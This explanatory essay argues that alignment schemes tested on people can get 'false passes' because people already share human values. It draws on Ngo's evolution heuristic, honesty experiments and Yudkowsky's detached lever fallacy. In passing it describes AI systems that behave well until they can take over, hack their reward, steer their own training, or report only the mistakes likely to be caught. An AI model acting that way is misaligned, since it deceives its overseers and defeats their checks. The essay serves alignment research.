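# False passes: when an alignment scheme succeeds on people only because people already share our values

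## What does it mean to test an alignment scheme on people?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend. This is hard partly because developers create neural networks through an automatic search. They choose a score, and the search adjusts the numbers inside the network until its output scores well. One commenter on *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes deep learning as a search over possible programs. Nobody writes the resulting program line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software, and nobody can simply read it to learn what it will do in a new situation.

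Some of the resulting failures are familiar, such as models deceiving users, flattering them, or giving way to prompts that get round their safeguards. Developers can measure these failures and train against them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But a good score doesn't show why a system behaves well. Rohin Shah, in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, a page of his forum posts, calls it a core safety question whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because good behaviour suits its plans until it can take over. The natural test would be to let the system gain enough power to take over and watch what it does, but Shah notes that this was never an option. Safety researchers have to use substitutes,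 and one is to put a human in the machine's place, either in imagination or in a laboratory.

The tester then tries out an *alignment scheme* on the person. An alignment scheme is a procedure meant to make an agent act as its overseers intend, such as a training method, a set of incentives, a form of oversight or a rule about reporting. The simplest example is reward and punishment, in which an overseer rewards actions that look good and penalises actions that look bad, expecting the agent to take more of the actions that look good. Another scheme requires agents to report their own mistakes, so that the overseer hears of errors nobody else saw. A more elaborate one is *debate*, in which two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each expert gains by exposing the other's errors, and the hope is that this lets the judge settle a question too hard to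 settle alone.

Offices, hospitals and courts have long used versions of all three, so it is natural to ask whether an alignment scheme would work if the agent were a human being. We call this question a *human test*.

This test is appealing partly because human beings are the only general intelligences we know well. We have centuries of experience of what they do with money, secrets and power, and of which institutions restrain them. A researcher can also apply the test to a proposal without knowing what kind of network the system will use or how its developers will train it, so the answer will not go out of date when the methods change.

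### Ngo's heuristic

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, described a test he applies to any proposed line of safety research. If we had been supervising the evolution of the human species, could we have used this research to make humans safe? If not, is there a compelling story about why the same thing will be easier with AI? Ngo granted that this standard might sometimes be too strict, but he valued it for catching vague or unfounded assumptions about how AI will develop.

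Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked whether "safe" meant safe by evolution's own objective, which is roughly to leave descendants. Ngo instead meant safe in the same ways that we want advanced AI to be safe. He imagined supervisors rerunning evolution in simulation, free to change parts of the process, including what it selects for, to ensure that whatever intelligent species emerged was safe in this sense. He also offered a version in which aliens oversee human evolution and judge the outcome by their own standards. That version is harder to think about because we don't know those standards, but Ngo presumed that present-day humans would fall short of them because we are quite aggressive and have goals without limit.

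Taken strictly, this is a severe test, because the supervisors start before there are any human values. They would have to instill empathy and the habit of telling the truth, among other things, so a scheme that works only on people who are already decent would fail. But a tester can easily end up asking a much milder question, which is whether the scheme would keep an adult of today, perhaps a colleague, in line. Evolution and upbringing have already given that adult many of the values the scheme was supposed to instill, so the scheme can get credit for their effects.

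Ngo's allowance for a "compelling story" matters because AI differs from people in ways that may help an overseer. Developers can copy a system, run it a thousand times on the same question, look at its internal states, or go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong, none of which an employer can do with a clerk. A scheme that relied on these abilities might work on AI even if it would fail on people. Ngo's allowance permits such a scheme, but the proposer has to say which difference helps and how.

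When Shimi asked for a research direction that passed, Ngo named debate as probably the best example. It made enough sense for people that researchers were already running debates with human participants. He favoured it because of one intuition about how human reasoning works and another about how a training process could produce the behaviour. Most other directions did poorly on the heuristic, which he said was one reason he was pessimistic about them.

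### Shimi's alternative

Shimi preferred to reason from the training process itself. *Local search* means improving by small steps. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works this way, with each step slightly changing the network's numbers in the direction that improves the score. *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment* (adamShimi, 2020) describes a technique based on this fact, which Shimi credits to the researcher Evan Hubinger. Someone using the technique starts with a feared problem and works backwards, looking for a way ordinary training could lead to it.

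Shimi's example is a system that scores points for as long as its camera sees his friend Tom smiling. Holding a photograph of Tom's smiling face in front of the camera earns full marks. Training could probably find this trick and keep it, because it is much easier than keeping Tom himself cheerful and small departures from it lower the score. Shimi concludes that such failures should be common, and known cases support this. If a researcher finds no such trick, they may have missed it, or the problem may need a different kind of learning algorithm from those now in use.

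He says one advantage of the technique is that it stops researchers from asking the more intuitive question, "How would *I* mess this up?" The warning also applies to human tests. Someone who imagines a person in the machine's place will tend to imagine human ways of cheating and human reasons not to cheat, and training may not produce either.

Shimi disagreed with Ngo, arguing that evolution was the wrong process to reason from and that human evolution was far too specific a case. Technology has let more people survive and reproduce, which weakens the selection that shaped them. Nothing comparable happens in gradient descent, where each step produces exactly one next program. Shimi also saw no counterpart in evolution to *gradient hacking*, one danger of gradient descent, in which a system acts to steer its own training updates.

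Ngo replied that evolution is also a local search, though it works on a population while gradient descent works on a single agent. He said little in his heuristic would change if gradient descent had shaped our genes. He liked Shimi's technique and counted it as part of his own, but he thought it lacked a way to tell whether an idea would still work with complicated training and fairly intelligent agents. His example was impact penalties, which lower a system's score for disturbing its surroundings more than it should. They make sense in simple settings, but Ngo had no idea how anyone would have applied them to the environment in which humans evolved. He inferred that we will not know how to apply them when training a general AI either.

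The two came close to agreement. Shimi suggested reasoning from local search for simple systems and from human beings for larger ones with many agents. Ngo accepted work on simple systems but wanted every safety technique to come with at least a rough intuition of why it would still work when scaled up. He repeats this concern in *ricraz's Shortform*, written under his forum name, where he complains of safety work that makes no attempt to scale to much more powerful systems. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

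Pope shares Shimi's doubt about evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the well-known forecast that the abilities of AI systems will shoot ahead of their training, as human abilities shot ahead of the slow process that created them. The objection weakens Ngo's heuristic less than it weakens the forecast, because a researcher can use evolution to find a flaw in a proposal without believing that AI training will repeat natural history. It becomes a problem for the heuristic when a proposal survives the exercise and somebody treats its survival as evidence about AI.

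### Filters and certificates

Researchers can use a human test in two ways. When they use it as a *filter*, they drop any scheme that would fail on people, unless its proposer can say why AI would be easier. This can throw out a good scheme, such as one that relies on reading a network's internal states. When they use the test as a *certificate*, they put more trust in a scheme because it would work on people, which can let through a bad one.

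Ngo's heuristic is mainly a filter, and it is fairly well justified in that role. In most respects people are the easy case, because they have a conscience and a reputation to lose, and they depend on one another. If a scheme fails even on them, we need a very good reason not to reject it. Success with people supports a much weaker conclusion, because these traits help the scheme so much. Ngo also said that his heuristic supported debate, which comes close to using it to certify a scheme, but he relied as well on a separate intuition about how training could give rise to debate.

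The same caution applies to a *human trial*, an actual experiment in which people take the place of the AI system. In a thought experiment, the tester can imagine anyone as the agent, even a demon, as the blogger Scott Alexander did in a story. But the tester has to predict the result from a sense of how people behave, which most testers acquired among relatives and colleagues who meant them no harm. In a trial, the tester observes how people behave instead of guessing, but can only test the people who volunteer. Experimenters can tell some volunteers to deceive the judge, as they have in trials of debate, but they still don't choose the volunteers' values.

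The volunteers bring *default alignment*, the good behaviour that people show with no scheme in place, because of empathy, norms, culture and habit. A *false pass* is a success on people that would not recur with an agent lacking their default alignment. The participants really did behave well, and the experimenters may have made no error in the trial. A larger sample would not expose the problem, because the extra participants would bring the same good will and produce the same result. The mistake is to apply the result to a different sort of agent.

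This can easily happen in an office. Suppose the manager of an accounts department requires staff to report any mistake they make the same day. A clerk reports paying an invoice twice, someone else reports sending a client's file to the wrong address, and a trainee admits to skipping a check. The manager decides that the rule works and recommends it to the department upstairs.

The clerk would probably have owned up without the rule, because she likes the colleague who would otherwise have had to untangle the payment. She would have told the manager in person, and now she fills in a form instead. If everyone in the department were like her, the rule would be an idle scheme, one that adds nothing. The trainee may be different. She felt bad about the skipped check but was afraid to mention it until the rule made it clear that people here are expected to speak up. The rule changed what she did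 by relying on a conscience she already had, which makes it a value-dependent scheme. A robust scheme would also get a report from someone with no such conscience.

Suppose the man at the next desk does not care about the firm, its clients or the people around him, and wants only to keep his job. When he makes a mistake that someone will probably find, he reports it, because hiding it would make things worse for him. Otherwise he keeps quiet. His reports go into the same log as everyone else's and look just as honest. The manager wanted the rule in order to learn about mistakes that nobody else would find, and those are the ones the man leaves out. The manager can't tell this from the log, because a mistake that nobody reports or discovers is never entered.

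Because the year with the staff went well, the manager now gives part of the invoicing to an AI agent and puts it under the same rule. That year might be some guide to how the agent will behave if the rule prompted the reports, but it is very little evidence if they came from the clerk's fondness for her colleagues. To tell which it was, the manager would at least need to know how often people owned up before there was a rule, and nobody kept a log then.

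## How well do people behave with no scheme at all?

Economists and psychologists have something close to what the manager of the accounts department lacked, which was a record of how people behaved before the rule. Over the past two decades, researchers have put tens of thousands of people in situations where lying would benefit them and nobody could catch them, and then estimated how much people lied. The results give a rough base rate for the default alignment that people bring to a human trial.

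### A lie that nobody can see

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) introduced the most widely used of these experiments in *Lies in disguise*. At the end of other laboratory sessions in Zurich, they gave each student a six-sided die and said that a roll would set the student's payment for filling in a questionnaire. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was then worth about 80 US cents), and a 6 paid nothing. The students rolled in private, with the experimenter out of the room, and reported their first roll on a computer. They were also invited to keep rolling as often as they liked to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the desk didn't reveal their first roll.

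Nobody can tell from this whether a particular student lied, because someone who claims five francs may really have rolled a 5. But a fair die lands on each face one time in six, so about 16.7% of a large honest group should claim each amount. The 389 students who were new to the task claimed the following:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
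| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of honest students from the number who claimed nothing, the payoff for rolling a 6. They assume that all of these students had really rolled a 6, because hardly anyone lies to earn less. Honest students roll a 6 one time in six, so there should be about six times as many honest students as claims of zero, which gives 39%. This estimate rests on just 25 students, so luck with the dice could easily move it by ten percentage points.

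At the right-hand end, the share of students claiming five francs, the most they could get, was 18.3 points higher than honest reporting would produce. Students who would claim five whatever they rolled would roll a real 5 one time in six, so the surplus must be multiplied by 6/5 to count them all. They make up at most 22% of the group. Many of the others lied a little. Far more students claimed four francs than honest reporting would produce, although they could have lied and claimed five.

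The pattern changed little when the experimenters tripled the payments. It also held when students took their winnings from an envelope of coins and dropped the sealed remainder in a box by the door, so that nobody could link a claim to a person. In another version, 34 students chose a sum from zero to five francs without rolling a die, and 85% took all five. The restraint in the original task therefore seems to come mostly from reluctance to lie, and less from unwillingness to take the full amount.

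The students were less honest in a second session. Among the 111 who returned, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. By the same method, only an estimated 27% were now honest, and 42% lied as much as they could.

### From one laboratory to many

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries, in which people privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or made a similar draw and were paid according to the result they reported. To compare tasks with different payments, it used a scale on which 0 means that a group earned what honest people would earn and 1 means that everybody claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical task with a top prize of one dollar, they earned 62 cents on average, compared with about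 50 cents for an honest group.

Larger prizes made almost no difference, even though the maximum gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. Claims were slightly lower when people repeated the task, the opposite of what happened in Zurich, so it is unclear whether people become less honest with practice. Abeler and colleagues also warn that, without further assumptions, this kind of data shows only how much money people left unclaimed, not how many of them lied.

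*The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, made those further assumptions. It covered 558 experiments and 44,050 choices, and included tasks in which people mark their own puzzles or send another player true or false advice. It estimated that up to 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks. In coin-toss tasks, about 30% of those who lost claimed to have won. It also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and omit dull ones, in almost all its measures.

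Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) sharply criticise these averages in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their methods blog, Data Colada. In one experiment, 60 people tossed a coin four times, and the meta-analysis put the share of liars at 100% because nobody reported zero tails. By chance, only about four of the 60 should have got zero tails. Another paper, in which people could earn a chocolate by reporting the right colour, entered the coin-toss average 48 times, once for each combination of country and condition. Counting it once would raise the average from 30% to 35%. Joe and colleagues conclude that such an average mostly reflects which experiments researchers happened to run.

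Gerlach's team corrected some errors and reported that the gap between the tasks had barely changed, with 30% lying in coin-toss tasks and 50% in die-roll tasks. They accepted that the averages reflect the settings researchers had chosen. Several papers on dishonesty have also been retracted, and the field has faced a series of fraud allegations, which is a reason to rely on findings that many laboratories share. One such finding is that people pass up money they could get by lying, but there is no similar agreement on the exact percentage of people who are honest.

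### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on people who, unlike laboratory participants, did not know they were being studied. Research assistants handed 17,303 wallets to employees at the counters of banks, museums, post offices, hotels and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each time, the assistant said they had found the wallet in the street, then left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited up to 100 days for an email.

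Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees there reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger. Security cameras and witnesses did not explain the difference. More than 98% of the cash was still in the wallets the researchers collected, so employees were not keeping the money and returning the rest.

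On average, neither the public nor economists predicted this result. When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to guess the American results, they predicted on average that people would return 73% of empty wallets but only 55% of those with the most money. The predictions of 279 leading academic economists were closer, though they too expected slightly fewer returns for the largest sum. This is a problem for anyone who imagines a human test instead of running one, because they rely on the same kind of guess.

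As Scientific American pointed out, the experiment cannot tell us what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. The recipients were at work, behind a counter, and a stranger had just asked them to take care of something. Counting emails may also miss some honest people, since an employee who never emails strangers may have kept the wallet safe and waited for the owner. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Yang and colleagues in China in 2023, with a mixed outcome. Email replies there were about as rare as before, but when the team also counted the wallets they recovered, people looked considerably more honest. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025) reported further experiments, which found that Chinese participants would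 be much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their belongings.

### Why people hold back

People seem to avoid lying partly because they don't want to look dishonest, and not only because lying feels bad. Abeler and colleagues tested several explanations for honesty in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn in which either 10% or 60% of the draws won the larger prize. The share of people who falsely claimed the prize was almost 30 percentage points higher when winning was common, and a false claim therefore less suspicious. The odds should not have mattered if people avoided lying only because it felt bad. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so there was a record of the true result. People exaggerated less, even though a double-blind procedure was meant to reassure them that they would not suffer for it later.

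So people care about looking honest, but that alone cannot explain their behavior either. Abeler and colleagues argue that if it could, participants would often have settled on the same safe report, but they never did. Changing what people believed about other participants' claims had no clear effect, which is evidence against simple imitation. The two models that passed all the tests combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

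Complete anonymity changed nothing in the Zurich envelope experiment, which seems to be evidence against the second wish. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that people also want to keep a good opinion of themselves. This would explain why someone takes four francs and leaves the fifth. It also fits with people having *internalised* norms, which they follow even when nobody is there to enforce them.

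Concern for others is part of why people behave well when misbehaving would hurt someone. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which was useful to the owner but worthless to them. The effect of the money itself needs another explanation, and in surveys people said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing. In the advice game, where a lie costs the other player money, senders lied slightly less as that cost rose, but about half of the messages were false.

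Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a mechanism that might underlie these motives. In posts from 2025, he describes two innate social drives, which he treats as reward signals in the brain. One is sympathy, which makes us feel good when someone we care about is happy and bad when they suffer. The other is approval, the pleasure of having people we respect think well of us. Byrnes argues that the second drive also responds to what we imagine others would think, so a person can feel proud or ashamed of something nobody will ever discover. On his account, upbringing shapes what these drives attach to, but it depends on the drives already being there.

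Byrnes's theory fits the experiments fairly well. Sympathy could explain the result with the key, and imagined approval could explain why people hold back in a private die roll, where there is no obvious victim. But none of these experiments measured a reward signal in anyone's brain, and a learned moral rule would predict much of the same behaviour. The theory is best taken as a hypothesis about where default alignment comes from, with weaker evidence behind it than there is for the behaviour itself.

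### It depends on whom you recruit

Some of the differences between groups are small. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 42% of men and 38% of women lied, and that each additional year of age lowered the chance of lying by about a quarter of a percentage point. The source of the volunteers mattered more. Experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, had 11 percentage points more liars than experiments with students, after adjustment for other differences. Joe and colleagues describe a die-roll experiment with 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom claimed either of the two best-paid numbers. Some people, including many with psychopathic traits, may have much less of the empathy that restrains everyone else.

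The situation also affects how much people lie. After similar adjustments, the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Ralph Hertwig, one of Gerlach's co-authors, says that dishonesty depends systematically on the conditions people face and is not simply an individual characteristic. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis of shared tasks with 10,923 participants, found that people lie more when their partners do.

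Countries are harder to compare. In the wallet experiment, employees reported between 14% and 76% of wallets, depending on the country, and national wealth explained only part of this variation. In the pooled die-roll and coin-toss data, knowing a person's country helped fairly little in predicting their honesty. Email habits may explain some of the difference between these results. Cohn and colleagues also found higher reporting rates in countries whose culture extends moral norms beyond people's own group. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that much everyday honesty is reserved for insiders. The experiment could not test this directly, because the shopping list and business cards were in the local language, which made every owner look like a local. Byrnes's theory also predicts that people behave less well towards outsiders, because in his account sympathy fades for people we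 don't care about and can even reverse for enemies.

Default alignment therefore varies with whom a tester recruits and what the tester asks them to do. Most of the evidence so far comes from university and college students, who were the participants in about 77% of the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues collected.

A scheme can get a false pass if a few dozen volunteers would mostly behave well for an afternoon without it. This can happen even if our record of war, fraud and violent crime means that humans don't count as aligned. These experiments don't refute that record, since they put only a few dollars at stake and nobody paid the participants to make the study fail. People who return wallets may behave very differently when they are frightened, have power over others, or are dealing with an enemy.

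Suppose a tester passes a reporting rule if at least 65 out of every 100 people who lose a private coin toss admit it. Going by the average in Gerlach and colleagues' data, about 70 would admit it with no rule at all, so a useless rule would pass. With a die roll, where roughly half of people lie, a useless rule would probably fail at the same pass mark, unless the tester had recruited an unusually honest group, such as nuns.

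## Why can a scheme work on people and on nothing else?

Even a rule that changes people's behavior can get a false pass. The reporting rule in the accounts department changed what the trainee did, but only because she already had a conscience.

### The lever and the machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous, described this kind of mistake in his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*. The name comes from an old science-fiction show he had only heard about. Its heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. Their captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides it must be the cause, prises it off and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the captain left behind the machinery it controlled.

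Yudkowsky thinks we make the captain's mistake because we see only the lever, though the effect needs both the lever and the machinery. The effect also comes and goes as the lever moves, while the machinery stays the same. Since we mostly notice differences, we attribute the effect to the lever alone, and then expect the lever to work where the machinery is missing.

One of his examples is the word "apple". Some AI researchers filled their programs with statements such as "apple is-a fruit", hoping to give the programs knowledge. The word reminds a human reader of years of seeing, holding and eating apples, while the programs had only the five letters.

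A controlled experiment does not correct the mistake by itself. Suppose researchers give a treatment to a randomly chosen half of a group in which everyone has the machinery. The results will correctly show that the treatment made a difference, but not what the machinery contributed, because nobody went without it.

### Kind parents and fur coats

Yudkowsky was mainly arguing against a proposal he had often heard, to make an AI kind by giving it loving and occasionally strict parents. This often works with children, but in his view it relies on machinery that natural selection built over millions of years, which an AI would not gain just from being treated like a child. An AI that cared only about making as many paperclips as possible would still care only about that after a loving upbringing.

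Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and grow the coat in response. Someone who moves the animal to a cold place and watches the coat appear may still conclude that the cold alone produced it. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly has more built in than a being that would be kind however it was treated. Yudkowsky concluded that unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness in response to good parenting, so a developer who can't program unconditional kindness has no hope of programming the kind that depends on parenting.

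A child may learn something that doesn't resemble what the parents provide. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages end up speaking a creole, which is a true language. The jumble lacked the creole's grammar, so that grammar must come partly from the children.

The essay is weakest where it assumes that programmers would have to write an AI's responses line by line. Training can produce responses that nobody planned, and whether training on human text supplies some of the missing machinery is an open question. Growing a fur coat is also only one way to deal with the cold. People put on coats in winter without any instinct about coats, because they dislike being cold and can work out what to do. A general ability to learn and plan can therefore replace a lot of special machinery, and some alignment schemes may need nothing more from the agent than that ability.

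Yudkowsky also suggests that anyone who doubts him try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. Both attempts would fail, but a fish can't even understand a sermon. A capable AI system might understand its whole upbringing and still have no reason to care about it. To apply the argument to such a system, we need to know whether it lacks the machinery that makes people care about what they are taught, and these examples don't show that.

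### Don't steal, or don't get caught

Alexander and Yudkowsky discussed punishment in a chatroom conversation. Alexander began with a story psychologists tell, in which parents punish a child for stealing and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most people end up with at least some real aversion to theft. A few, such as sociopaths, learn only to avoid getting caught, and would probably steal all the time if they had absolute power. He asked why an AI system shouldn't internalise the rule, as most children do.

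Yudkowsky answered with the example of the fur coat. He said that human children come with a set of ready-made parts, which the right experiences assemble into something like ordinary morality. The Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of selfless citizen and failed, because children don't come with the parts for one. Byrnes's two social drives, sympathy and the wish for approval, are plausibly among the parts they do have.

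Alexander offered another explanation that needed no special moral parts. When a five-year-old tries to steal a biscuit, the child's brain could learn either of two rules, "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". The child is bad at judging when anyone will notice, so following the second rule keeps leading to punishment and the brain learns the first. Later the child becomes clever enough to steal safely but never goes back to test the second rule again.

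Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with some rules, such as a rule against pressing a red button that is harmless if you also press a blue one. He denied that it explained honesty, but his evidence was weak. The Soviet experience was not a controlled test of how children learn. He also cited the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. People do badly with abstract rules but much better when the task is about catching cheats, such as underage drinkers. He took this as a sign that humans have an innate cheat detector. But everybody already knows the rule about drinking, and that alone could make it easier to check.

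The experiments on private die rolls don't distinguish between the two explanations either, because both predict that many adults will hold back from lying even when nobody can catch them.

For a human test, it may not matter much which of the two men is right about the machinery, because on either account the same punishment can teach different agents different things. Even in Alexander's version, punishment teaches honesty only if the learner is clumsy at first and then stops experimenting. An AI system that could already hide what it had done when the punishments began might learn the other rule instead.

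Alexander then asked whether a network would also learn "don't steal" if engineers gave it the size and structure of a brain and the same experiences. He expected that it would, almost by definition. Yudkowsky said no, because evolution and childhood are two separate learning processes. By his rough estimate, evolution encoded the brain's wiring instructions in about 7.5 megabytes, and childhood learning then grew out of them. He suggested that empathy might fit into so little space if a brain already predicts other people by pretending to be them. A small addition could then make it feel some of what it imagines they feel.

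Alexander agreed that he had confused the two processes, which in AI happen together through a single algorithm. His question was still a good one. He had asked about a system with the brain's innate structure, while Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about what gradient descent would do to a large network without it. If somebody worked out what evolution had built in, engineers might be able to build it in too. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody can yet say in detail how genes produce empathy.

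### Support factors

Researchers who study public policy call the machinery *support factors*, meaning things that have to be in place, besides the cause we are interested in, for that cause to have its effect. Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, give the example of a tax on sugary drinks. When shops raise their prices, people may buy less because of the cost. For that to happen, they have to notice the increase and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. The tax might also work by reminding people of health warnings, but then they have to care about their health, remember the warnings and connect the new price with the tax. Sales might fall by the same amount either way, but the tax would depend on different things about the customers.

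Cartwright and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on factors that could plausibly change and to treat the very stable ones as background. This is sensible when a policy moves from one town to another, but it would be bad preparation for replacing a clerk with an AI agent, because the human conscience, which planners can usually take for granted, may be the factor that changes.

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, puts the point in an equation:

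Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here *u* is one person in a study, Y is the outcome, X is the policy, and *a* and W cover that person's starting point and everything else that affects the outcome. The term *b* is the difference the policy makes to that person, which depends on their support factors. For an alignment scheme, Y is the chance that the person behaves as the overseer intends, and X is 1 with the scheme and 0 without it. A good randomised trial measures the average of *b* among its participants.

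That average will be the same in another population if every combination of support factors is as common there as it was in the trial. Otherwise, Cartwright says, any match between the two averages is an accident. Suppose every volunteer has a conscience, and *b* is zero for anyone without one. The trial could measure the scheme's effect on the volunteers very precisely, and the figure would still be wrong for an agent without a conscience.

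### A programme that worked in Tamil Nadu

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie's example of the problem is a nutrition project that began in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1980. Workers weighed young children, gave food to those who were growing poorly and taught mothers how to feed them better. Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, calls it one of very few programmes in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale over a long period. According to Cartwright, World Bank evaluators credited between half and three-quarters of the improvement to this project and other nutrition programmes in the same areas.

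The World Bank then supported a similar project in Bangladesh, which ran from 1995 to 2002. Its monitoring data showed severe malnutrition falling sharply, and the Bank decided to expand the programme nationwide before anyone had evaluated it. But *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation* (White, 2009) explains that malnutrition was falling across the country because rice yields and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper. The charity Save the Children compared project areas with other areas and found no difference. White's team at the Bank found no significant effect on average, though the most malnourished children did benefit.

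Mothers in the project areas had learned the lessons, but many didn't act on them. White's explanation is known as the mother-in-law effect. In rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and where a wife lives with her husband's mother, the mother-in-law runs the women's side of the home. Members of one focus group said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. The planners had barely considered the role of husbands and mothers-in-law. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) counted 35 references to mothers in the original appraisal document, but only one to husbands and one to mothers-in-law.

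Other things went wrong too. Nearly 70% of the children who qualified for extra food were not getting it, partly because the workers had trouble reading the growth charts. More than a third of the women whose children did get food said they had never discussed nutrition with a worker or attended a meeting about it. Among pregnant women, 32% shared their food supplement with someone else. White and Masset (2007) attribute the gap between knowledge and practice to women's lack of resources, including time. The mother-in-law effect is probably real, since women who lived with their mothers-in-law took part less often in the more conservative areas, but these figures don't show how much of the failure it explains.

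People have disputed both halves of the comparison. Levinson and Rohde (2005), in *Responses to*, said that a critical article about the Bangladesh project used flawed data and gave a biased picture. The World Bank staff who ran the project rated its outcome satisfactory, while the Bank's evaluators rated it moderately unsatisfactory. The Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005) gave the project a small role, if any, in the country's better nutrition. White says that nobody has evaluated the Tamil Nadu programme rigorously by today's standards. The comparison also assumes that mothers in Tamil Nadu controlled their children's food.

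The blog post *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) sets out Cartwright and Hardie's two conditions for concluding that a policy will work here because it worked there. The policy must play the same causal role in both places, and its support factors must be present here too. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, illustrate a lack of support factors with class sizes. Smaller classes improved reading in Tennessee but not in California, which was short of teachers and classrooms. In Bangladesh, they think the problem was the causal role rather than support factors. Teaching mothers did not play the same role there because mothers did not decide what children ate.

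In *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of their book, Weinberger (2014) objects that this distinction depends on how we describe the situation. We could write one equation for both places, with separate terms for educating mothers and educating mothers-in-law. Control over food would then be a support factor like any other. The label makes little difference to someone judging an alignment scheme, who has to ask what the scheme relied on under either description.

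Weinberger's other objection is more troublesome. Cartwright and Hardie say that the lesson from Tamil Nadu was to educate whoever has power over the family's food. But if mothers in Tamil Nadu also looked after the children, the lesson could have been to educate whoever looks after the child, which would fit the Indian results equally well and could give different advice in Bangladesh. Similarly, the manager of the accounts department could say that the rule makes agents report mistakes, or that it makes agents report mistakes if they feel guilty and are afraid to speak. A year with only decent staff would fit both descriptions.

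### Three kinds of scheme

Invented figures can illustrate how these differences would appear in a test. Suppose that with no scheme in place, people who share our values pass 90% of the time, while agents who don't share them pass only when good behaviour happens to suit them, which is 20% of the time.

| | People who share our values | Agents who do not |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 90% | 20% |
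| Idle scheme | 90% | 20% |
| Value-dependent scheme | 98% | 20% |
| Robust scheme | 98% | 90% |

The idle scheme changes nothing. Its 90% looks impressive only to a tester who doesn't know that people would have scored 90% without it. The World Bank was in roughly this position when it relied on monitoring data from Bangladesh.

The value-dependent scheme removes eight of every ten failures among people, and a large trial with a comparison group would detect this. The scheme does nothing for the other agents. In Cartwright's equation, the average of *b* is 0.08 in the first column and zero in the second, because shared values are a support factor.

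The robust scheme has the same effect on people but also raises the other agents from 20% to 90%. A tester who studies only people can't tell it from the value-dependent scheme, however many take part, because both schemes produce 98% in people.

The small improvement among people is also a poor guide to a scheme's strength. When 90% already pass, even a perfect scheme can add only ten percentage points. The robust scheme adds eight points in the first column and seventy in the second.

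A real scheme may not fit into one row. It might raise the second figure to 50%, or lower it. Cartwright gives a hypothetical case in which social workers press fathers to attend parenting classes. Some fathers learn to look after their children better, but others feel publicly humiliated and become violent. A reporting rule could backfire too, if the man at the next desk won the manager's trust by regularly confessing to harmless things.

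### How far the argument goes

The detached lever argument shows that the second column can be much worse than the first, but not whether it is for any particular scheme. Every scheme depends on some machinery in the agent, but that machinery may have nothing to do with sharing our values.

One old way to divide a cake is for one person to cut and the other to choose. Both must want more cake and be able to see which piece is bigger, but they don't have to be fair-minded. If anything, the method works more reliably when they are greedy. In the accounts department, software that flags any invoice number paid twice would catch the clerk's mistake and the same mistake by the man at the next desk, as long as neither could tamper with it.

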